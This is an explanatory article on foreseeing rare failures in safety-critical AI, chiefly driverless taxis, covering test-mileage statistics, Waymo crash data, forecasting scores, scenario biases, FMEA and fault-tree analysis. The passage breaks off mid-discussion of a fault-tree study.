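# Anticipating Rare Failures of Safety-Critical AI Systems

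## Rare failures of AI systems and why testing misses them

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people or cause serious damage. A mission-critical system is one whose failure defeats the purpose of the operation that depends on it. Machine-learning software now runs in both kinds of system, including driverless taxis. The failures that matter most are often so rare that none occur during years of testing and ordinary use. Engineers use structured foresight to find these failures beforehand. It consists of repeatable procedures for generating and examining possible failures, including unprecedented ones.

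A truck loaded with traffic lights can cause a rare failure in a car following it. The car's vision software correctly detects the traffic lights, but they are cargo moving with the traffic. Software that treats every traffic light as a working signal may brake for them in the middle of a freeway. *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin, 2023) uses this example to distinguish errors about scenes from errors about objects. Cars have crashed because their software mistook a concrete barrier for the horizon, an object error that a better detector might have prevented. A better detector would not prevent the braking behind the truck, because the software already identifies the traffic lights correctly.

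### Failures, hazards and losses

A failure mode is a way in which a component or system can fail to do what is needed. A loss is an outcome, such as a death, that those responsible for the system or affected by it consider unacceptable. A hazard comes between the two and is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the conditions around the system are bad enough.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an October 2025 crash near the Golden Gate Bridge that involved a failure mode, a hazard and a loss. A routing error sent a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, onto a freeway that it was not equipped to drive on. The car could not continue and the road had no shoulder, so it stopped in the right lane. Over the next two minutes and 18 seconds, four vehicles drove around it. Then an SUV that was trying to get past hit a pickup truck,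 which crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. The routing error was the failure mode, the stationary car in a live lane was the hazard, and the crash was the loss. The hazard was the same while the first four vehicles got past safely. The car created it by stopping, which is normally the cautious thing to do.

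Risk combines how often losses occur with how bad they are. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, write the risk that remains in a system as an average over scenarios:

residual risk = E[f(x)] = Σ P(x) · f(x)

Here x is a scenario, meaning a sequence of events on the road, and P(x) is its frequency in real use. These frequencies make up the operating distribution. In the simplest version, f(x) is 1 if the system behaves unsafely in the scenario and 0 if it does not, so the formula gives a failure rate. Replacing the 1 with a measure of harm gives risk in the fuller sense.

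An engineer who calculates total risk by adding up the risks from a list of hazards in effect assigns zero probability to any hazard not on the list. A burst tyre is on every engineer's list, and it adds a small amount to the total because it has a low probability, which engineers can estimate from records. But a truck full of traffic lights was probably on very few lists before a self-driving car first encountered one. Estimating the other risks more carefully does not correct for the omission.

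A closed world is an environment where designers can list every situation that might arise. Amos-Binks and colleagues give the board game Go as an example. Home insurance comes close, since insurers know about fire and flood and hold long claims records. In an open world, situations arise that the designers did not list. Public roads are an open world, and Amos-Binks and colleagues criticize developers for releasing self-driving cars onto them after testing in closed-world simulations.

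Suppose a driverless taxi service has a fairly ordinary design. Each car carries cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such a mix of sensors indispensable. Vision software turns the sensor data into a list of objects, and a planner picks the route and the next manoeuvre. If the planner cannot continue, a fallback pulls the car over, and remote staff can help with a scene that the software cannot interpret. The service's operational design domain, the conditions it was built for, covers one city's streets, excluding freeways, in any weather except snow.

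Any of these parts can fail, but the service can also fail when every part works as designed. When the taxi is behind the truck, its cameras detect traffic lights, the lidar confirms solid objects in the same place, and the planner brakes, as it should for a signal. The taxi then stops in moving traffic, and the fallback can't help because it can only stop the car.

### What a clean test record proves

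Suppose the taxi service runs n trials and sees no failure. How high could the failure rate still be? Call the chance of failure in a single trial p. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the chance of getting through all n without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so long a clean run would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

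p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000. This is weaker than it sounds, because a system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average would still get through all 1,000 without a failure more than a third of the time. The rule has the advantage of not requiring a list of possible failures. The bound covers failures nobody had imagined as well as familiar ones, because either kind would have counted against the system in the trials.

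*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, with each mile as a trial. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover. This distance is the minimum because it assumes no deaths during the test, and completing it would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers.

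More precise estimates need far more driving. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a tester has to observe about 96 deaths, calculated as (1.96/0.2)², which takes 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's figures for deaths and more common events, all at 95% confidence.

| What the driving should establish | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
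|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The wait also gets longer as the cars get safer, since there are fewer failures to count. Most of the data then carry little information about the events that matter, a problem he and colleagues call the curse of rarity. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi that merges onto a main road at constant speed, ignoring another car approaching at the same speed. The danger zone reaches 5 metres either side of the merge point, and the two collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. At any other spacing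 the taxi merges without a collision, and the mile counts as safe even though the taxi ignored the other car. Sampling methods that concentrate on dangerous situations can cut the number of trials, though they depend on a good model of traffic.

Aviation sets a much harder target of one failure per billion flight hours. For comparison, the human death rate on American roads is roughly 270 per billion hours at 25 miles an hour. By the rule of three, a test of the aviation target would need three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the general argument with an even stricter example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the average wait for a failure would be 1.14 million years with one unit on test, and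 114 years with 10,000.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked at two ways around the problem. One is to test a program, fix the bugs that appear, and extrapolate from the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed six bugs. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the ten-hour target only after 23 repairs, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

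The other way is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system acts on the majority, then two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. This assumes that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli accept the assumption for electrically isolated hardware that wears out, but not for design mistakes, because different programmers can go wrong on the same difficult input. They cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. Testing can't confirm the assumption either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who concluded that the versions fail independently would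 underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. A self-driving taxi's cameras and lidar cover each other's blind spots, but real traffic lights carried as cargo fool both. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific grounds support only "relatively modest" claims of reliability.

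### What driverless taxis have logged

Fleets are now much larger than the 100 cars in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo had more than 4,000 taxis in 15 American cities by the autumn of 2026. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through the end of June 2026. At the pace Waymo gave earlier in the year, over 4 million miles a week, the total would have passed 275 million in July.

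That mileage is enough to compare injury rates. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and in 0.01 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 0.21. Waymo calculates the human figures itself and raises the injury figure to account for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, still nearly four times Waymo's. Researchers at the IIHS, the American car insurers' institute, reached a similar result, finding 81% fewer injury crashes over 50 million of those miles, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. They also found 68% fewer crashes of all kinds, although in Austin the taxis crashed slightly more often than human drivers did.

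Waymo does not compare fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The 275 million figure also requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's cars had been involved in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. In two of them, human drivers ran into the back of empty Waymo taxis. In the third, a human driver hit a pedestrian, whose body then struck the side of a Waymo car. Waymo was not at fault in any of them, but the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like count has to include these.

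With three events instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 7.75. Over the roughly 300 million miles driven by then, that gives an upper bound of 2.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than twice the human death rate. Excluding crashes that other people caused lowers the bound to about 1, but the human rate would then have to exclude such crashes too. The true rate may well be far lower, as the steep drop in serious injuries suggests, but the miles driven so far are not enough on their own to show it.

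Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, so it sets no useful bound for driving on freeways or in a Minneapolis winter.

### Why learned components make it harder

Conventional software is, as Butler and Finelli put it, either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Nobody can write such a specification for the taxi's vision software, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Developers use a large set of labelled examples instead. Testers can check the software against more examples, but without a complete description of correct behaviour, they cannot work out what remains untested.

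Engineers usually test the hardest cases and assume the easier ones are covered, but this assumption is less reliable for AI systems. Li and colleagues tested it in simulation on eight openly available autopilots, four built from separate modules and four that use AI from end to end. All four AI autopilots sometimes passed a hard case but failed an easier version of it, in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases for the manoeuvres affected. Only one modular autopilot did so. In one test, an AI autopilot merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point. When a second car was added 10 metres behind the first, the autopilot waited, although the second car should have made no difference.

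Seven of the eight autopilots braked inconsistently, including most of the modular ones, so learning is not the only cause. Apollo, a modular system, needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than it needed from that same speed partway through braking from 30. A successful braking test from one speed therefore did not show that the car would stop as well if it started braking at a lower speed. Commercial taxis use other systems, so the percentages do not apply to those taxis, but the finding undercuts the common assumption that passing one test shows a system is safe in similar situations.

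Software updates cause another problem, because the rule of three needs p to stay constant and retraining the vision software may change it. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo mostly pools miles from all its software releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for firm conclusions, and it relies on a separate safety review to clear each new release. The pooled figure describes the fleet's history well enough, but using it as evidence about the current release assumes that the new software is at least as safe as the old. If the fleet drove 4 million miles a week on one release for two months without a death, the upper bound on that release's death rate would still be about 8.6 per 100 million miles, roughly eight times the human rate.

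Unlike one driver's bad habit, a weakness in robotaxi software affects every car that runs it. The news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) notes that in May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway trips in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data contained no crash of that kind in Phoenix. Shared software also weakens the assumption of independent trials. If a city starts using a new type of road barrier, thousands of taxis may meet it within the same week, and the miles they drove without incident before then provide no upper bound on how many will misread it.

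## How structured foresight differs from forecasting

Forecasting means assigning probabilities to outcomes that somebody has already defined. If a city is about to install a new type of road barrier, an operator of driverless taxis might forecast how likely its taxis are to hit one. The operator might also use structured foresight to identify what could go wrong once the barriers are up, including problems that have nothing to do with hitting them. For example, the barriers might narrow a street so much that a taxi pulling over leaves no room for an ambulance.

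A forecaster needs a precise question. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) recommend a clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will a taxi hit one of the new barriers at more than 10 miles an hour before June 30?" passes, but "Will the barriers cause problems?" is too vague. The forecaster answers with a probability, perhaps 3%, and on June 30 the operator can score it against what happened.

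Foresight produces a list of possible failures and the conditions that would lead to each. It succeeds if engineers find something in the list worth acting on. If they read about a taxi blocking an ambulance and change where taxis pull over, the exercise has succeeded even if no taxi ever blocks an ambulance. Acting on a forecast, by contrast, makes it impossible to score. If an operator responds to a forecast of a 3% chance of failure by retraining the vision software, the risk falls, and nobody can tell afterwards whether 3% was right. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that forecasts in politics and markets may instead help to bring about the events they predict.

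Some researchers do both forecasting and structured foresight. Madhav Marathe of the University of Virginia described his group's COVID-19 models at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022). The group's four-week forecasts matched the later counts of cases, hospitalizations and deaths reasonably well, except when cases suddenly jumped. Its scenario models had no such counts to be checked against, and Marathe said that they were used for planning instead. He also pointed out that people forget about events that did not occur, which makes it hard to keep paying for precautions.

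### Three forms of anticipatory thinking

Psychologists call the mental work behind foresight "anticipatory thinking". In *Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment*, Geden, Smith and colleagues (2019) define it as the deliberate exploration and analysis of relevant alternative states of a system. They treat it as related to prediction but distinct from it, and divide it into three forms that differ in where the analyst starts and in which direction they work.

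Prospective branching starts from the present, works forward to several possible futures, and identifies the signs that would point to each. Suppose a street festival will close six streets next month. Driverless taxis might all divert down the same road, or so many might need remote help at once that the staff fall behind and cars wait in traffic. A growing queue for remote help would be an early sign of the second outcome.

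Backcasting starts from one possible future and works back to what could have caused it. Engineers might start with a driverless taxi stopped in a freeway lane, even though the service's operational design domain excludes freeways. The car could have got there because of a routing error, as a Waymo car did in October 2025, an out-of-date map, or a police officer waving traffic up a ramp. Each cause has its own warning signs. One sign of an out-of-date map would be a rise in the number of places where what the cameras record doesn't match the map.

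Retrospective branching starts from the present and works back to past states that nobody observed. For example, a self-driving taxi brakes hard one night on an apparently empty street, and no one is hurt. It may have detected a reflection, or a picture of a traffic light on a van that had since turned the corner, or a sensor may have failed for half a second. The engineers list these possibilities because each would need a different repair. If they fixed only the most likely cause, the real fault could remain in every car.

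Analysts can't work through every combination of conditions. Twenty conditions that are each either present or absent, such as rain, roadworks or a lost data connection, give more than a million combinations. Geden and colleagues argue that people cope by considering only useful and plausible states, which takes both creativity and knowledge of the field. Foresight can fail at this step because an analyst may leave out the state that matters. Much of the structure in structured foresight is meant to make the selection depend less on what happens to come to mind.

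### Systems built for average performance

*The Anticipatory Paradigm*, a 2023 paper in AI Magazine, combines anticipatory thinking with what it calls the optimization paradigm. It addresses rare, high-impact risks and calls for a change in how people evaluate AI systems. In machine learning, optimization usually means adjusting a system to minimize its average error over many examples. Amos-Binks and colleagues argue that training on observed examples conflicts with learning to handle these risks.

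Suppose the developers of a driverless taxi test its vision software on ten million images, one of which shows a truck carrying traffic lights. They retrain the software, and it now gets 100 more of the ordinary images right but misreads the truck. The error rate falls by about 0.001 percentage points, so by that measure the new version is better. Developers should count dangerous mistakes more heavily, but they can do this only for scenes in the data.

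An average also doesn't show where errors occur. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) criticizes the traditional reliance on aggregate statistics such as average error, using the example of six systems whose successes are distributed differently over winding and foggy roads. If a taxi fails only on sharp bends in thick fog, the operator can keep it off winding roads in fog, but no such restriction would help with a taxi that has the same average error and fails in no discernible pattern.

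Preparing for a bad outcome does not always require predicting it. Amos-Binks and colleagues propose testing AI agents on Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, a computer game with more than 600 kinds of monster in which death is permanent. A player who expects trouble can retreat into a corridor, where monsters can attack only a few at a time. This helps against many kinds of monster, so the player does not need to know which is coming. Similarly, a taxi that always keeps a clear place to pull over within reach is better prepared for many kinds of trouble, even if it cannot predict which will occur.

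### What scores can show about rare events

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (The original version adds up the squares for both possible outcomes, which doubles every figure.) If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

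p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the event's true probability, so an honest and accurate forecaster does best on average. But for rare events the advantage is tiny. If the true probability is 0.001, a forecaster who says 0 has an expected score of 0.001, and one who says 0.001 has an expected score of 0.000999.

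The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0 and it does not occur, the score is −ln(1) = 0, the best possible. If it occurs, the score is −ln(0), which is infinite. Since the event has some chance of occurring, the expected score is also infinite.

| Forecast for an event of probability 0.001 | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
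|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001000 | infinite |
| 0.0001 (ten times too low) | 0.0009998 | 0.0093 |
| 0.001 (exactly right) | 0.000999 | 0.0079 |
| 0.002 (twice too high) | 0.001000 | 0.0082 |
| 0.01 (ten times too high) | 0.001080 | 0.0146 |

The Brier score penalizes forecasters no more for ruling out a rare event than for doubling its probability. Measured from the best possible score, the penalty for overstating the risk tenfold is 100 times the penalty for understating it tenfold, although most safety engineers consider understating the risk the worse mistake. The logarithmic score also penalizes the high forecast more, but by a factor of about five, and it gives forecasters a strong reason never to assign a probability of 0 to something that could happen.

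These are averages, and they may take many questions to show. In a tournament of 500 independent questions, each with a true probability of 0.001, there is a 61% chance that no event happens. If none does, the forecaster who said 0 every time has a perfect record and wins under either score. Under the Brier score, the accurate forecaster's average lead is 0.000001 per question, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.000063. The expected lead reaches two standard errors after (2 × 63)² questions, or about 16,000.

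Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid questions about very rare events. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the tournament that made "superforecasters" famous. Scoblic and Tetlock report that Tetlock's best forecasters scored 30% better than CIA analysts with access to classified information. However, AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* points out that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The result is good evidence about skill in that range, but little evidence about whether the same people can tell one chance in a thousand from one in a million.

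Waiting longer helps with only some questions. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about slow and unusual changes in national borders and in which countries have nuclear weapons. The last questions could not be settled until 2022. Taxi software changes many times in a fraction of that period.

Forecasts can be scored only on questions that someone asked. If the engineers of a self-driving taxi never considered that a truck might carry traffic lights, there is no forecast to score when the taxi brakes behind such a truck.

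### Why a detailed scenario seems likely

Foresight has its own weakness with probabilities, because detail can make a scenario more believable without making it more probable. For example, a taxi blocking an ambulance seems unlikely. Many people find it more believable that a marathon closes the main roads, the diverted taxis crowd into one narrow street, a phone mast fails under the load, and a taxi that can't reach its remote staff blocks an ambulance. The longer story can't be more probable, because every case of it is also a case of a taxi blocking an ambulance (P(A and B) ≤ P(A), where A is the blocked ambulance and B is the rest of the story). Judging the combination to be more probable is called the conjunction fallacy.

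Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people give an event a higher probability when the question includes a cause. In 1982 they asked 245 students about the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake. They then put similar questions to 115 people, mostly professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group gave a 0.14% chance to the United States and the Soviet Union suspending diplomatic relations. Another gave 0.47%, more than three times as much, to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension.

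Some psychologists attribute part of the fallacy to how people understand words such as "probable". That explanation works less well here, because everyone chose from a scale of percentages. But nobody saw both versions, so the results don't show which estimate was wrong. The story may have raised one estimate, or the students asked only about a flood may have failed to think of earthquakes, in which case they needed more foresight. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination but misleading as the main tool for judging probability.

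Scenarios can also make total risk look too small. People tend to judge an outcome that requires a series of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Complex systems usually fail in the second way. If a taxi service has 200 separate ways to fail on a given day, each with a chance of one in 100,000, the chance that at least one occurs is about one in 500. A team that studies one vivid story may overestimate the probability of that story and still underestimate the total risk.

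Asking for counts instead of percentages partly corrects the error of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were also over 55. With this wording, 65% of students gave the larger figure to the narrower group. When the question was how many men out of 100, only 25% did. A safety team could likewise ask in how many of 100,000 trips each event would happen.

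### Should anyone score foresight?

In *Challenges for Engaging in Anticipatory Thinking*, the psychologist Gary Klein (2018) lists judging analysts by their forecasting accuracy among the misguided ways to improve anticipatory thinking. He thinks the purpose of thinking ahead is to prepare a response, and that analysts should flag the most threatening events, which may not be the most predictable. *Anticipatory Thinking*, an earlier chapter by Klein, Snowden and Chew, describes people starting to think this way when they suspect that their margin for error has become too small.

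The Brier figures are one reason to agree. An analyst who gives a 1% chance to a failure whose real chance is 0.1% has raised a useful alarm, but can expect a worse score than a colleague who gave it no chance. Klein also argues that organizations resist surprising ideas, with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger as one example, and that people keep quiet because they fear losing credibility if they are wrong. Scoring them on accuracy could well increase that fear.

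Forecasters reply that nobody can be held to account without probabilities. *Learning from the Science of Cognition and Perception for Decision Making* (National Academies, 2018) records a 2018 workshop talk by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, who ran the winning team in the IARPA tournament with Tetlock. She argued that nobody can score vague terms for uncertainty, so analysts who use them can hardly learn to do better. A list of 400 things that could happen to a taxi cannot be refuted, because almost any accident will resemble some item on it. The list is also too long to act on in full. Whoever decides which 20 items to fix first is judging how probable they are, and does not judge any better by leaving those probabilities unstated.

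The two camps also disagree about mental shortcuts. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that anchoring on a first estimate, or judging by what comes easily to mind, distorts risk assessment at every step from analysts to planners. Klein lists the same shortcuts as aids to speculative thinking. Both views can be right if they apply to different tasks. Remembering the stranded Waymo car is a good way to think of other places where a taxi might stop, but a poor basis for estimating how often taxis will stop.

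Klein's objection is strongest against using accuracy as the only measure, but it doesn't settle what to use instead. In a report on a symposium about anticipatory thinking, Amos-Binks wrote that the community still had to decide what counts as success and how to measure it. Forecasters routinely assign probabilities to several outcomes, so the report is too narrow when it distinguishes forecasting from anticipatory thinking as concerned with a single correct answer. One group at the symposium had also found that tools for anticipatory thinking improved forecasting accuracy.

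Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer (2019), in *Anticipatory Thinking*, proposed a numerical test for plans that compares the sources of failure a planner mitigates with those the planner identifies, and weighs the precautions against the resources they require. The test does not measure completeness, the share of important failures that an analysis has found, so a planner could score well by finding three minor problems and fixing all of them.

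### Combining the two

Scoblic and Tetlock think scenarios and forecasts can make up for each other's weaknesses. Scenarios are too broad to guide a decision, and a single forecast is too narrow. They propose writing a cluster of short-term forecasting questions for each scenario, whose answers give early signs of which future is coming. For a scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, one of their questions was whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. No single answer settles which future is coming, and the questions should differ enough that one misleading sign doesn't dominate. If most of the forecasts in a cluster move the same way, planners have reason to reconsider their plans before any of the events has happened.

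The taxi engineers could do this with the car stranded on a freeway by turning the causes and warning signs they found through backcasting into questions. This quarter, will staff have to cancel more than 20 routes that lead onto a ramp? Will the city open the new interchange before the next map update? These events are common enough, and the questions are settled soon enough, for scores to measure forecasters' accuracy. If forecasters raise their probability estimates for both events, the operator can keep taxis away from the interchange until the map is updated.

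Several organizations have tried combining scenarios with forecasting. For *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology imagined worst cases, identified the trends that would have to converge to produce them, and then wrote questions with the forecasting platform Metaculus. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi and Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Hickman of Metaculus, turns this into a cycle. Planners break scenarios down into drivers and observable signals and keep the most informative questions. They then revise the scenarios as the forecasts change, and re-examine their assumptions when an answer surprises them. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, by Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), likewise recommends using forecasting to supplement scenario planning, not replace it. Others propose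 that experts price imagined scenarios, much as insurers price unusual risks.

These are mostly proposals and worked examples, and they do not yet show that the combination prevents more disasters than either method alone. *Future Indices* describes how Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a simplified form of question clusters on a platform called Foretell. Foretell's eventual successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has since closed.

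Forecasters may learn to predict a warning sign, such as how often driverless taxis will head for a freeway ramp, but they still have to judge how often a stranded car would lead to a crash. Questions about freeways also don't help them anticipate a truck full of traffic lights, because someone has to think of that scenario before anyone can write a question about it.

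## Analysing components and deviations one by one

For decades, engineers have looked for possible failures by going through designs piece by piece and asking the same questions about each piece. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each component and works up to the effect on the whole system. Fault tree analysis starts from a loss, or another event that engineers want to prevent, and works down to its causes. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers take each flow between components, such as the braking command a taxi's planner sends to its brakes, and ask how it could differ from what the designers intended.

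### From the component upwards

*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) describes the usual steps of an FMEA. The team draws a block diagram of the system and lists the ways each block could fail. It works out the effects and causes of each failure mode, records them on a worksheet and decides what to change. According to AIAG (2019), an American industry group, FMEA is the car industry's most commonly used risk analysis method.

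Many teams also rate each row from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise. Detection is how likely the planned checks are to miss the problem before release, so 10 means that they would almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three gives the risk priority number. Here are four rows for a driverless taxi, with invented ratings:

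| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision software | Misses a pedestrian at dusk | Taxi may brake too late | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 |
| Brake pads | Squeal in wet weather | Passengers complain | 4 | 6 | 4 | 96 |
| Front camera | Keeps sending the same image | Planner acts on an old scene | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| Brake controller | Ignores a braking command | Taxi hits whatever is in front | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |

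A brake controller failure could kill someone, but it ranks last, well behind the squealing pads. The ratings only put failures in order, so a severity of 8 doesn't mean twice as bad as a severity of 4, and multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. AIAG and the German carmakers' association VDA (2019) objected that the risk priority number gives all three factors equal weight and can't distinguish between the different combinations that come to 80. There are 21 of these, including a potentially fatal failure with severity 10, occurrence 4 and detection 2, and a trivial one with severity 2, occurrence 4 and detection 10.

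The two associations' joint handbook of 2019 replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" of high, medium or low, which the team looks up in a table. According to *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a guide by the software company Relyence, the table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection. For a high-priority row, the team has to recommend an improvement or write down why the existing controls are good enough. SAE International's FMEA standard, *J1739* (2021), also includes the method. In an earlier edition, SAE International had already discouraged teams from relying mainly on a threshold for the risk priority number.

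Action priority separates many of the rows that come to 80, but it ranks the brake controller below the squealing pads. The handbook's table gives low priority to any cause rated 1 for occurrence, whatever its severity, and the pads get medium. This is reasonable if the rating is right, because a 1 is supposed to mean that the design has ruled the cause out. But when a failure is very rare, the team can seldom confirm the rating by testing. If the true rating is 2 or 3, the row may deserve much more attention, so the evidence for every occurrence rating of 1 with a severity of 9 or 10 needs a separate check.

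An FMEA usually considers one failure at a time. A system with 200 components has 19,900 pairs, too many to work through by hand. The team can also miss an effect that doesn't follow the connections in its diagram. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the DC-10 airliner as an example of experts overlooking how a system works as a whole. The plane's designers had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems.

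### From the loss downwards

A fault tree starts with one unwanted outcome, called the top event. The analyst identifies what could directly cause it, then what could directly cause each of those causes, and stops at basic events that need no further breakdown. Gates connect each event to its causes. An event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, and an event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do.

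Suppose the top event is that a self-driving taxi fails to brake for a pedestrian. The probabilities are invented and apply to one encounter:

| Event | How it arises | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi fails to brake for the pedestrian | Both sensors fail OR the brakes do not respond | 0.0000012 |
| Both sensors fail | Camera fails AND lidar fails | 0.000001 |
| Camera fails | Basic event | 0.001 |
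| Lidar fails | Basic event | 0.001 |
| Brakes do not respond | Basic event | 0.0000002 |

If the events are independent, the rules are

AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

OR: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) ≈ P(A) + P(B)

The OR rule's approximation is accurate when both probabilities are small. Here the AND gate gives 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, and the OR gate adds 0.0000002 for the brakes.

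A tree is useful even without numbers. Analysts look for its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause the top event. In the taxi's tree, these are brake failure alone and the failure of the camera and lidar together. In Teikari's example, two pumps can each fail in four ways and either pump can do the whole job, which gives 16 minimal cut sets of two events each. A cut set with only one event deserves more attention because that part has no backup.

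The AND rule is also where fault trees most easily go wrong. Suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both sensors, such as a passing truck that covers the front of the taxi in mud. The calculation becomes

shared causes: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

separate causes: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009

total ≈ 0.00005

The chance of losing both sensors is about 50 times higher than before, and nearly all of it comes from shared causes. A third sensor would cut the risk to 1 in a billion if all three failed independently, but if the mud covers that one too, the risk stays at about 1 in 20,000. Engineers would do better to mount one sensor where the mud can't reach it.

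In the tree, a common cause is a basic event that leads to the loss of both sensors without passing through the AND gate, so it forms a cut set of its own. An analyst can include it only if they know about it. Slovic and colleagues recount that a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables were not kept apart. An analyst who treated the five systems as independent would have multiplied five small probabilities and found a negligible chance of all five failing.

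The 5% share is assumed, and the result is almost proportional to it. A share of 1% gives about 0.00001, and 10% gives about 0.0001. An operator with a new combination of sensors has few joint failures from which to estimate the share, so precise values elsewhere in the tree do little to make the result precise.

### What people notice when a branch is missing

The taxi's fault tree has no branch for the vision software or the planner, although either could cause the top event. Someone checking the arithmetic could easily overlook this omission.

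*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice such gaps. Students saw a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the main branches removed. Everyone estimated how many out of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see, and was warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. The experimenters then repeated part of the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

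Anyone who fully allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "all other problems". The last column shows the resulting figure, based on the answers of people who saw the full tree.

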